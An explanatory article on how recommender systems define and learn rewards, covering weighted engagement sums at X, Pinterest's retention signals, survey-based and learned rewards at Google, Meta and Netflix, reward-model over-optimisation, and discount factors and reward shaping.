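A sum also can't make one behaviour's value depend on another. A click followed by an immediate exit earns the same click points as a click followed by ten minutes of reading. Engineers usually solve this by defining a new behaviour. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the latest code by a user, Peter Mick, X's formula by December 2026 included a bonus of 0.385 for clicking into a post and staying at least ten seconds. The formula is still a sum, and engineers decide what counts when they define the behaviour and set its ten-second threshold.

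Tencent's ranking score instead adds up the logarithms of the predictions. Zhang and colleagues chose this because the predictions differ greatly in size. With logarithms, each further increase in a prediction also adds less to the score. Since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, a very low prediction for one behaviour can greatly lower the whole score.

Linear rewards double count correlated signals when each weight is estimated separately. Suppose people who like a video spend ten more minutes in the app the next day than people who do not, and the same is true of people who share it. If the same people do both because they enjoyed the video, ten points for a like and ten for a share give twenty points for one ten-minute difference. Estimating both weights in a single regression avoids this, but when two behaviours nearly always occur together, the points cannot be reliably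 divided between them from the data.

X may soon face the problem. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, described new models to predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. X had not explained how these would combine with existing signals, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X already gives points for viewing time, so a long post could earn credit for the same attention more than once unless X lowers other weights.

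### Weights that go stale

A weight fitted to last year's behaviour can be wrong this year, because users and the mix of content change and creators learn what the ranking rewards. Platforms adjust their weights often. When Twitter's code came out in 2023, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, twice the later figure of 13.5.

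Mick has followed the changes since August 2026. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of 86.4 likes to 78.7. It rose from 2.2 to 2.8 copied links, because the weight on a copied link stayed at 20. We can't tell from the weights alone whether X's engineers changed their minds about what matters or were correcting for changes in how often people do each thing.

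A weight can become outdated when creators respond to it. Within days of the August release, Foreground Digital was advising readers to "make posts people forward". In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and the code names a check for "copy link bait". X says the ranking will ignore predicted replies to posts with the reply label. Mick could not confirm that this was in force, because the last switch is not in the public code. A copied link is good evidence that someone found a post worth passing on, but weaker evidence if the post asked readers to copy it.

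### A compromise that no weights select

Even accurate, current weights can rule out a policy the designers would prefer. Suppose a news app scores three policies on how well they entertain and how well they inform, with non-negative weights w₁ and w₂.

| Policy | Entertains | Informs | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only comedy | 10 | 0 | 10w₁ |
| Only news | 0 | 10 | 10w₂ |
| A blend | 4 | 4 | 4w₁ + 4w₂ |

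If w is the larger of the two weights, one of the extreme policies scores 10w, while the blend scores at most 4w + 4w = 8w. No weights can therefore select the blend, even though neither extreme beats it on both goals. If the blend had scored 6 on each goal, equal weights of 1 would have selected it, by 12 to 10.

The usual reply is that the app does not need the blend, because it can toss a coin each day between comedy and news. This averages (5, 5), which beats the blend's (4, 4) on both goals. The reply is correct for average results. If a system can randomise among its policies, any average result that it cannot improve on one goal without losing on the other is the best result for some set of weights.

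No choice of weights makes the coin toss score higher than both all comedy and all news. With equal weights, the two extremes and every mixture of them score the same. If the weights differ even slightly, one extreme scores highest, so a small change to a weight could switch the whole feed from comedy to news. A designer who wants (5, 5) has to specify it another way, for example by requiring a minimum score on each goal.

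Mixing can also hurt the people who receive the extremes. If half the users always get comedy and the other half always get news, the averages are still (5, 5), but nobody is both entertained and informed. If each user's satisfaction equals the lower of their two scores, the blend gives everyone 4 and the split gives everyone 0. Giving each user comedy and news on alternate days would solve this if people judge the app on the whole week, but not if a single bad day makes them leave. The defect in linear weights therefore matters where a platform cannot mix policies or where extremes do harm. Elsewhere, a mixture of extremes does at least as well as the compromise that linear weights fail to select.

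### How Pinterest chose its signals

Adjusting the weights cannot fix a reward that adds up the wrong behaviours. Pinterest, where people browse and save images known as Pins, kept a weighted sum for ranking and looked for better behaviours to include in it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* describes how Pinterest's engineers searched for behaviours that occur during or soon after a visit and predict later return, even after accounting for related behaviours.

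The engineers began with people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them then became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The engineers trained a model on hundreds of thousands of examples to predict from a single day's activity who would become a regular user. Given one person who did and one who did not, the model identified the regular user 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

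On Pinterest, tapping a Pin enlarges it (a "closeup") and leads to related Pins to explore. The engineers measured activity in two ways. First, they compared the day's activity with the user's own history. Second, to control for exposure, they divided the count of each behaviour by the number of Pins the user saw, then subtracted the user's normal rate.

| Behaviour | Link with becoming a regular user | Same link, controlling for exposure |
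|---|---|---|
| Light engagement with many categories | Positive | Negative |
| Clicks on Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Variety of starting points for exploring related Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Use of many parts of the app | Positive | Negative |
| Deep engagement with many categories | Positive | Positive |
| Engagement with related Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Saves | Positive | Positive |

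Someone who normally clicks 2 of 40 Pins might click 6 of 200 on a long evening. The number of clicks has tripled, but the rate has fallen from 5% to 3%. The Pinterest team concludes that counts of shallow activity mostly reflect how much people browsed. The negative signs need care, though, because a rate also falls when its denominator rises. If long evenings of browsing often precede a return to regular use, clicks per Pin will look harmful even if clicks do no harm. The behaviours that stayed positive under both measures are safer choices.

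Data on individual visits supported the same conclusion. After saving and enlarging a Pin on Homefeed, the app's main feed, users made an average of 7.80 further feed views, compared with 4.45 from Homefeed in general. People whose visits lasted more than five minutes also came back sooner, by a median of 2.2 hours. All this screening evidence is observational, as the team acknowledges. Someone furnishing a flat, for example, will save more Pins, stay longer and return sooner whatever Pinterest recommends.

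The engineers turned the results into three families of reward:

- **Deeper sessions.** A recommendation earns credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same visit, with a discount factor that reduces the credit at each step.
- **Penalties for shallow views.** A recommendation loses points if the user enlarges the Pin, leaves it almost at once and does nothing of value afterwards.
- **New uses.** Training counts an example double if the user engaged with a Pin unlike any of their established interests.

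A/B tests on Homefeed provided causal evidence, which the screening could not. Each test ran on 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. Pinterest separates core users from less active ones. A "successful session" is a visit with at least one meaningful action, such as a save, a search or a closeup.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, less active users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, less active users |
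|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalties for shallow views | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New uses | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The deeper-session reward also raised weekly active users by 0.1%. This is stronger evidence than the rise in successful sessions, which include some of the rewarded actions. The team later added the same kind of reward to notifications, and weekly active users rose by about 0.11%. None of these tests followed users for more than about a month.

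The penalty figures come from a second attempt. In the first launch, the engineers counted any closeup shorter than one second as shallow for all users. Homefeed's overall metrics improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement worsened among less active users. The change also sent more people from Homefeed into related Pins while reducing engagement that began in other parts of the app, so some of Homefeed's gain was engagement shifted from those parts.

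Among core users, the chance of a further action rose sharply once a closeup lasted about one second, but among less active users it rose at around half a second, so the penalty had been treating some fairly ordinary looks as failures. The engineers lowered the threshold to 0.5 seconds for less active users, kept it at one second for core users, and searched again for the best penalty weight. In a month-long test, unsuccessful sessions fell by 0.40%, total time spent rose by 0.35%, and the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both groups. Because the threshold and the weight changed together, it is unclear from the test how much each contributed to the recovery.

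## How is a reward learned from data?

Pinterest's engineers used data to choose which behaviours to count, then gave each one a fixed weight. With a learned reward, a trained model calculates the value instead. Designers must choose what the model predicts, which data to train it on, and where in the recommender to use its predictions. Four systems show the main options.

| System | What the model predicts | Training data | Use of the prediction |
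|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Whether a user would call an item satisfying | Survey answers | Multiplies the engagement reward in training |
| Meta | Whether a user would expect to return for similar posts | Survey answers | Raises or lowers the ranking score |
| Netflix | How strongly an engagement goes with long-term outcomes | Past behaviour | Weights the examples in training |
| PrefRec | Which of two user histories is better | Pairs of histories with a label | Supplies the reward for each recommendation |

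### Satisfaction surveys

Someone who watches a video to the end may have loved it or regretted it. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, a Google project from 2021, published in 2025, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues analysed over two million interactions for which users had answered a survey. Satisfaction varied widely even among people who had finished the same share of an item.

The survey asks users to rate something they recently watched or read from 1 to 5. Only about 2% respond, and the platform gets one answer for every few thousand engagements, which is far too few to train a recommender on. The team therefore trained a small neural network to predict the answers that everyone else would have given. It takes the recommender's own numerical description of the user and the item, and estimates the probability s that the user would give a 4 or a 5. The reward for a recommendation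 is then:

reward = engagement × s, if s is above 0.75

reward = 0, otherwise

Suppose engagement is measured in minutes watched. Under simple multiplication, a 10-minute view with s = 0.9 gets a reward of 9 and a 15-minute view with s = 0.7 gets 10.5, so the longer but less satisfying video gets the larger reward. With the threshold, the first view still gets 9 but the second gets 0. In live tests, simple multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement, whereas the version with the threshold did both.

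Christakopoulou and colleagues tested the reward for over a month in one of the services that supply candidates to the platform's ranker. The control group used the same kind of learner with a reward based only on engagement. Satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Both figures depend on predictions from a separate satisfaction model, because survey answers are rare. The actual survey answers also improved, with 0.48% more five-star ratings and 1.89% fewer one- and two-star ratings. Users disliked 1.11% fewer items and dismissed 3.03% fewer, although the team had not trained the satisfaction network on either signal. This is good evidence that users had a better experience, but none of these figures measures whether they kept coming back.

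### Stated intention to return

Google's survey asks about a past experience, while *Retentive Relevance*, a Meta paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), tested a question about the future. Straight after a video, the app asked users how likely they were "to return to [platform] to view more posts like this", with five options from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The question appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

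The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they ran two other surveys separately under the same conditions. One asked users whether the video was worth their time (76,263 answers), and the other asked how well it matched their interests (58,872 answers).

People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them. To correct for this, the team estimated each user's probability of answering from their age group, region, activity and time on the platform, and gave more weight to answers from users who were less likely to respond. For example, if light users answer half as often as heavy users, each light user's answer counts twice as much as a heavy user's.

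The team then tested whether each survey helped predict who would return the next day. Their baseline model already used 28 days of history, the same day's activity and details of the video. "Low-signal" users are those with little past engagement.

| Information available to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Baseline and intention to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
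| Baseline and "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Baseline and match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Five percentage points is a surprisingly large gain from one answer about one video. The question's wording may explain part of it. People who open the app every day can truthfully answer "likely" after almost any video, in which case their answers reflect their habits more than the video. Such answers would help predict retention but be useless for choosing what to show.

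A live test is a better guide to whether the answers help with ranking. The team trained a model to predict the probability p that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely", and used it to adjust the existing ranking score:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − p), so the penalty grows as p falls.
- Between these values, the score stays the same.

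The thresholds are cautious. Above 0.76, about 80% of the model's positive predictions were correct. The A/B test lasted 14 days.

| Measure | Change | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper's table gives these as percentage changes, but its text calls them percentage points. Complaints fell clearly, while the gain in sessions, the only measure of retention, was barely distinguishable from zero. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day predictions and a two-week test cannot establish longer-run effects. They also did not test the other two surveys live, so the evidence that the return question works better than those surveys comes only from the offline predictions.

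### Netflix's proxy rewards

Netflix learns mainly from what members do. Pan and colleagues define a proxy reward as a function of a member's interactions with a title, such as playing, finishing or giving a thumbs-up to it. Engineers form a hypothesis about which behaviour indicates lasting satisfaction, write it into the reward, train a new policy and run an A/B test. Some feedback takes weeks to arrive, so separate models predict it in the meantime.

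*GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix model that generates a member's whole home page. In its examples of how Netflix's reward system assigns values, a series that a member watches in one night earns more than a film they watch for ten minutes, and a title they abandon earns a negative reward.

GenRec, the Netflix ranker built on a language model, uses the outputs of such reward models as weights in training. For each past engagement, the ranker estimates the probability pᵢ that the member would choose that title from the catalogue. Training minimises the reward-weighted loss:

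loss = −Σ wᵢ log pᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight that the reward models give to engagement i. Suppose that, of 100 members in similar situations, 60 briefly tried a film and 40 finished a series. Without weights, the ranker would learn probabilities of 60% for the film and 40% for the series. If a brief try has a weight of 0.5 and a finished series a weight of 3, the weighted totals are 60 × 0.5 = 30 and 40 × 3 = 120, so the probabilities become 20% and 80%.

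Some of GenRec's weights serve business aims rather than long-term value. They adjust the balance between films, games, live events and podcasts, or between new and old titles, so the final weight isn't a pure measure of satisfaction.

Li and colleagues chose this method over reinforcement learning because it is simpler, more stable, cheaper, and easier to deploy and maintain. In preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning outperformed ordinary supervised training, but its computing costs were too high.

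Weighting can also only amplify choices that members have already made. If the old system never showed a documentary to a certain kind of member, there is no engagement to weight, and the new ranker is unlikely to recommend it. Changing the reward may therefore not fix the failed search described earlier. How much the weights contribute to GenRec's results is also unclear, because the live test compared the whole new ranker with the old one and did not include a version of the new ranker without the weights.

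### Preferences between user histories

It is hard to say how much one video contributed to someone's loyalty to an app. It is much easier to see that one user is visiting more often and another is drifting away. Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, an early attempt to use such judgments, trained a reward model on pairs of user histories. A "teacher" marks which history in each pair is better, and the model learns a reward r̂ for every recommendation in it. If R_A and R_B are the sums of these rewards over histories A and B, the model's probability that the teacher prefers B is:

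P(B preferred to A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

With totals of 2 for A and 3 for B, the probability that the teacher chooses B is about 73%. Training adjusts the individual rewards until the probabilities fit the teacher's choices as well as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the learned reward r̂, which turns a judgment about a long history into feedback on each recommendation.

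The experiments used 20,000 pairs of histories from a short-video platform, each covering 100 recommendation requests. Although the paper's title mentions human preferences, a script rather than a person compared the histories in each pair, based on how far users' session length and visit frequency rose above their own averages. The learned reward could therefore reflect only these two measures of engagement.

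Xue and colleagues evaluated the resulting policies on the recorded histories of other users, giving more weight to sessions the new policy would likely have produced. PrefRec scored 1.77 on visit frequency, and the best alternative scored 1.14. They compared PrefRec with other training algorithms but not with a hand-written reward. They also did not test the system on live users, so the results show that the method is workable but not that it improves retention.

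### How the short-term bias returns

A learned reward can be as short-sighted as a count of clicks, most simply because its target is short-term. Kuaishou's short-video recommender, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), compares the time someone spends on a video with their own viewing times for videos of similar length. If they watch a one-minute video for longer than they watched 80% of the similar videos in their history, it scores 0.8. This removes the advantage that long videos have in a simple count of minutes. The report justifies using viewing time by its close correlation with time in the app and with activity over seven days. But a gripping video that the viewer later regrets watching can score as highly as one they value.

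The other targets have similar weaknesses. A survey shown straight after a video cannot record regret felt the next morning, and a user's return the next day is weak evidence of what they will do over the next six months. Netflix's high reward for watching a series in one night could favour bingeing, although Li and colleagues want to avoid too much binge-watching at the expense of discovery. Netflix relies on A/B tests to detect such problems.

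#### Users who were already active

Even a model trained on real long-term outcomes can wrongly attribute heavy users' habits to what they watched. Suppose an app has 1,000 heavy users, 80% of whom return next month whatever they watch, and 1,000 light users, 20% of whom return. Watching clips doesn't affect whether anyone returns, but 800 of the heavy users watch them and only 200 of the light users do. As a result, 68% of clip watchers return, compared with 32% of other users.

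Return rate of clip-watchers: (800 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 68%

Return rate of everyone else: (200 × 0.8 + 800 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 32%

A naive reward model would attribute a gain of 36 percentage points to clips and lead the system to recommend them to everybody, even though the difference within each group is zero. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a Google study, guards against this error by comparing people who start with the same visit frequency and looking for behaviours that predict more frequent visits five months later. PrefRec's script similarly measures each user against their own average. Neither method removes every difference between users. Someone who has just started a long train commute may watch more and return more, whatever the app recommends.

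#### People who do not answer

Rewards based on surveys can also be biased by who responds. Most answers to Google's survey are favourable, possibly because people prefer to answer about things they enjoyed. Christakopoulou and colleagues gave unfavourable answers several times more weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the actual share of favourable answers. This stopped the model from learning to predict that everything is satisfying. The method does not correct for dissatisfied people who never answered, because the adjustment is based only on those who did.

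Meta's weighting adjusts for non-response, but only on characteristics the company can measure. Among users of the same age, region and level of activity, those who liked the video may still be more likely to answer. People who have already left the platform answer no surveys, so the data may contain too few examples of whatever drove them away.

### When the policy exploits the reward model

The remaining problem arises only once a recommender optimises the learned reward. A reward model overestimates the reward for some recommendations, and a policy that maximises predicted reward will tend to choose them.

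The more items a system searches for the highest predicted rating, the more it overestimates the rating of the item it picks. Suppose users would rate each of 1,000 videos 3 out of 5, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest prediction among ten of the videos will be about 3.8 on average, and the highest among all 1,000 will be about 4.6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of a method best known for training chatbots, notes that this overestimation can occur even when a model is accurate on average over the data used to test it. Errors also tend to be larger for items that few people have tried, and a new policy may show many of these.

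Researchers call the result reward hacking, or over-optimisation of the reward model. The clearest recent evidence comes from generative recommenders, which produce recommendations one after another, much as a language model produces words. In *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) took models trained to imitate users' past choices and trained them further with PPO and DPO, two methods used to train language models. Both relied on a learned reward model, which scored recommendations for PPO and picked the better of two for DPO.

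The team measured quality by the hit rate, the share of tests in which an item the user chose next and rated highly appeared among the top ten recommendations. Changes are relative to the imitation model, except on Netflix's data, where the baseline is a model trained with simple reward weights.

| Data | Method | Change in hit rate | Change in predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | PPO | −72.0% | +15.8% |
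| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | DPO | −93.2% | −12.8% |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | PPO | −29.5% | +0.4% |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | DPO | −87.7% | +17.7% |
| Amazon Books | PPO | −68.8% | +4.0% |
| Amazon Books | DPO | −96.8% | +13.5% |
| Netflix | PPO | −14.7% | +13.4% |
| Netflix | DPO | −99.1% | +19.2% |

In seven of the eight cases, the predicted reward rose while the hit rate fell, as expected from over-optimisation. The exception is DPO on the smaller MovieLens dataset, where both fell, so something else must have lowered the hit rate. With PPO on the larger MovieLens dataset, the predicted reward hardly changed, so reward hacking is a less convincing explanation for the fall in hit rate.

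The reward model was also poor, usually predicting ratings on the three public datasets less accurately than a simple average of each item's past ratings. A better model might have held up longer, and Chidambaram and colleagues expect PPO and DPO to do better where reward models generalise well. The hit rate is also flawed, because it counts any item the user did not choose as a miss, even one they would have loved. A policy that found better items would therefore score badly, though a policy is unlikely to find them with such an inaccurate reward model.

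Evidence from live systems is less detailed. Pan and colleagues report that better input data or network designs often improve Netflix's offline results but leave live metrics flat or make them worse. They attribute this mostly to a proxy reward that is not fully aligned with long-term satisfaction. The improved model scores higher on the proxy but serves members less well until engineers revise the reward.

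*GenPage* describes a milder example. A version trained to predict the reward for each title and row raised Netflix's core engagement metric by 0.24% in a 14-day test. It also unintentionally changed the mix of new and established titles, series and films, and higher- and lower-quality engagement. Wang and colleagues suspect that the new model's stronger personalisation exposed flaws in components kept from the old system, including the reward system.

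Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that, on five datasets, reinforcement learning made the first few recommendations more accurate but caused the model to miss more of the right items in a list of several hundred. This matters because many platforms pass such a list to another ranker, and a test of only the first ten results would not detect the problem.

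### Safeguards

One way to prevent a policy from exploiting a reward model is to train the policy only on rewards from users' real behaviour. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by weighting each past choice by exp(r/λ), where r is the observed reward, such as a star rating, and λ controls how strongly the system favours high rewards. A five-star choice counts about 7 times as much as a three-star one at λ = 1, and about 55 times as much at λ = 0.5. If λ is too small, the system fits random variation in the ratings, and if λ is too large, the system merely imitates past behaviour. In offline tests, values between about 0.5 and 1 worked best, and the method raised the hit rate by 7–13% over imitation on the public datasets.

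Kuaishou's use of real viewing times serves the same purpose. *OneSearch-V2* (2026), which describes a generative search system, also replaces its reward model with direct feedback from behaviour, on the grounds that reward models overfit to a narrow part of the historical data. GenRec is partly protected in the same way, since its reward models score only engagements that happened. None of these methods lengthens the horizon over which reward is maximised. Chidambaram and colleagues' experiments maximise the immediate reward, so a system could avoid reward hacking completely and still be myopic.

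A system that needs predicted rewards can use them selectively. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), from JD.com, keeps training the recommender on real choices and adds the reward model's feedback only where the recommender performs poorly and the reward model clearly separates good items from bad. The reward model had almost no influence on average, but it had a strong influence on some of the hard examples. In its best offline result, the method raised the hit rate from 11.01% to 12.18%, and it produced statistically significant engagement gains in a live test.

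Netflix's experimental reinforcement learning version of *GenPage* needs predicted rewards because it learns from pages that no member has seen. To limit reward hacking, Wang and colleagues add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The reference model imitates Netflix's existing pages, where the reward model has the most data. The researchers report no comparison of results with and without the penalty, and they have not yet tested this version on members. The predicted reward rose in their offline evaluation, but they call this evaluation largely circular because it scores pages with the same reward model used to train the policy.

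Other safeguards concern the timing of training. In PrefRec's offline tests, results got worse if the policy began learning before the reward model had any training, or if the reward model stopped learning once the policy had started. Google similarly trains its recommender on engagement alone until the satisfaction network is accurate enough, but Christakopoulou and colleagues do not report testing that step separately.

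To make evaluation less circular, Wang and colleagues propose scoring pages with a second reward model that the policy never trains on. Google's live test already did something similar by measuring satisfying engagement with a model that had a different design and different inputs. The two models were not fully independent, because both predict survey answers and a bias in who responds could affect both. Christakopoulou and colleagues also suspect that one of their design choices worked better partly because it matched how the evaluation model was trained. The falls in dislikes and dismissals are more persuasive evidence, because Google counted them directly.

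## How far ahead should the reward look?

A reward model can score a recommendation accurately but leave out its effect on next month's visits. To count that effect, engineers have to lengthen the horizon, usually by raising the discount factor γ. A return visit 20 steps away keeps γ²⁰ of its value, which is about one millionth at γ = 0.5, 12% at γ = 0.9 and 82% at γ = 0.99.

Looking further ahead adds noise, because each extra step brings in everything else that affected the user at that step. Suppose the reward at each step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other steps. The discounted sum then has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²). The table shows how clearly two kinds of effect stand out from that noise. An immediate effect adds 0.1 to the current reward only, while a lasting effect adds 0.01 to the current reward and every later one.

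| γ | Weight on a return 20 steps away | Noise | Immediate effect ÷ noise | Lasting effect ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1.15 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 2.29 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 7.09 | 0.014 | 0.141 |

The amount of data needed to detect an effect depends on the square of these ratios. Raising γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the data needed by about 50 for the immediate effect and divides it by about 200 for the lasting one. So whether a long horizon helps a learner depends on how long the effects of recommendations last, which differs between products.

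Real users are noisier than this. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare measuring a recommendation's long-term effect to measuring what one unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health. They used a Spotify test in which each user received a single podcast recommendation from one of two policies. Even with 2.56 million recommendations, total podcast listening over the next 60 days was too noisy to distinguish the policies. A second estimate counted only listening to the recommended show and used data on how long earlier listeners had stayed with such shows. Its standard error was more than 350 times smaller, and the estimate from total listening would need over 120,000 times as much data to match it. This precision depends on assuming that a recommendation affects later listening only through the show it recommends.

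### Passing credit backwards

The obvious way to assign credit is to give each recommendation all the reward that followed it, which lets in all the noise. Most long-horizon systems use temporal-difference learning instead. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from making recommendation a in state s, and repeatedly moves it towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just observed, and s′ and a′ are the next state and recommendation. If someone subscribes on Friday, Friday's estimate rises first. Thursday's then rises because it leads to Friday's, and so on back. The method needs only pairs of consecutive steps, but it passes errors backwards along with the credit.

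Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) explain in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* that when a neural network learns this way from old logs, its estimates can become unstable or diverge, a problem researchers call the deadly triad. In their offline tests on data from the retailer JD.com, the performance of two standard algorithms peaked after about 40 rounds of training and then deteriorated rapidly. Training stayed stable when the team added a learned simulator of users for the system to practise on.

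### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Engineers often make a delayed reward easier to learn from by adding smaller rewards along the way. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additions are safe. Take any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state, and replace the reward r with:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that the policies that are best under r′ are exactly those that are best under r. The reason becomes clear once the added terms are written out with their discounts:

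Step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

Step 1: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Step 2: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Step 1 subtracts the γΦ(s₁) that step 0 added, step 2 subtracts the γ²Φ(s₂) that step 1 added, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The second term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the user started, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

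Suppose Φ is 10 for a user with a podcast habit and 0 for one without, and γ is 0.9. The system earns a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9 as soon as it creates the habit. If the user drops the habit at the next step, the system loses 10, which is 9 after discounting. If the user keeps it for good, the system loses 1 at every later step, and those losses also add up to 9 after discounting. Either way, the later losses cancel the bonus, but the learner gets an early signal that it has reached a promising state.

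An ordinary engagement bonus has no matching deduction. Suppose a return tomorrow is worth 10 points. A sensational feed gets 4 clicks and a 50% chance of a return, and a calmer one gets 2 clicks and a 60% chance. Counting only returns, the calmer feed scores higher, 6 points to 5. A bonus of 1 point per click puts the sensational feed ahead, 9 to 8, and any bonus above half a point per click reverses the order. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus not of the potential form changes the best policy in some decision problem.

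However, a potential cannot lengthen a horizon. At γ = 0, the added term is −Φ(s), which is the same for every recommendation the system could make. A potential also cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing, because it preserves the policy that is optimal under that reward, so designers who want different behaviour have to change the reward itself.

### Rewarding the return itself

The most direct change is to reward the system for how soon people come back. Zou and colleagues did this at JD.com. Their reward was a weighted sum of clicks, browsing depth and a return term, which was a constant divided by the time until the next visit. They trained versions of the system on different parts of the sum, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and evaluated them by reweighting two days of logged visits.

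| Reward used in training | Estimated clicks per visit | Estimated days until return |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2.62 | 6.96 |
| Return time | 3.72 | 3.93 |
| Weighted sum of all three | 4.03 | 3.90 |

The return-time version scored higher than the click version even on clicks. This is odd, because no system can outperform one that has found the best policy for clicks on that measure. Either training on clicks alone failed to find that policy, perhaps because clicks give the learner a poorer signal, or the reweighted logs gave a misleading estimate. Zou and colleagues report no live test that could show which explanation is right.

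Kuaishou later applied a similar idea to live users. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses eight weights for the ranking score each time a user requests videos. It is designed to minimise the total time between a user's sessions, over many sessions.

The effect of a discount factor depends on what counts as a step. Cai and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1 between requests in the same session and to 0.95 between sessions, so a return time five sessions away keeps 77% of its weight. If they had applied 0.95 at every request, and each session had 20 requests, the same return time would have kept about 0.6%.

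Return times also depend heavily on the user, so the team divides each actual return time by the time predicted for that user. Lower scores are better. Someone expected back in 24 hours who returns after 12 scores 0.5, while someone expected back in 6 hours who returns after 12 scores 2. The team also uses separate policies for very active and less active users, so that the active group's habits do not dominate the learning.

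In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, a basic version of the method brought users back after an average of 2.001 days with γ = 0 and 1.961 days with γ = 0.9. The full system reduced the average to 1.892 days. Even with γ = 0, the method credited every request in a session with the next return, so it was not myopic in the usual sense. The comparison between the two γ values therefore measures the benefit of looking beyond one return, which was smaller than the combined benefit of the team's other techniques.

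The live test compared the full system with an automated search for ranking weights. After about 100 days, people opened the app 0.450% more often, daily active users were up 0.2%, and next-day and seventh-day retention were up 0.053% and 0.063%. Most measures rose slowly for 80 days and then sharply for the next 20, so a test of ordinary length would have missed much of the gain. Cai and colleagues do not explain the jump.

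They also rewarded the system for watch time, interactions and reaching unfamiliar user states, reasoning that engagement and return time are correlated. These bonuses are not potential-based, so the policy that scores best on the combined objective may not be the one that brings people back soonest. Kuaishou's newer recommender, OneRec-V2, uses the viewing-time reward described earlier.

### Signs that come before a return

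Changes in how often people visit can take months to appear. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a 2022 Google study, followed 2 million infrequent visitors and found that only 2.3% had become frequent visitors after five months. In an analysis extended to ten months, those who became frequent visitors took a median of 14 weeks to do so.

The team looked for early behaviours that could stand in for becoming a frequent visitor. Given two users, only one of whom became a frequent visitor, a model using their first four weeks' behaviour picked the right one 69% of the time. Among users who had consumed similar amounts at the start, its accuracy was between 57% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The two most consistent predictors were the diversity of topics a person consumed and how soon they returned to the home page and engaged properly with something.

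Other behaviours changed more as people became regulars. For instance, the share of their topics that they returned to repeatedly rose from 15.3% to 46.9%. But this share was a weaker early predictor, and it may be more a result of frequent visiting than a cause.

Google built each predictor into the reward as a multiplier:

diversity reward = original reward × exp[5 × (diversity after − diversity before)]

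home-page reward = original reward × 11, if the user returns to the home page soon enough

The diversity term contains a before-and-after difference, a little like a potential, but the multiplication stops increases and decreases from cancelling. If diversity rises by 0.1 and then falls by 0.1, the rewards for two items change from 10 each to 16.5 and 6.1, for a total of 22.6 instead of 20. The reward can therefore change the best policy. Google intended this because the original reward left out something the company cared about.

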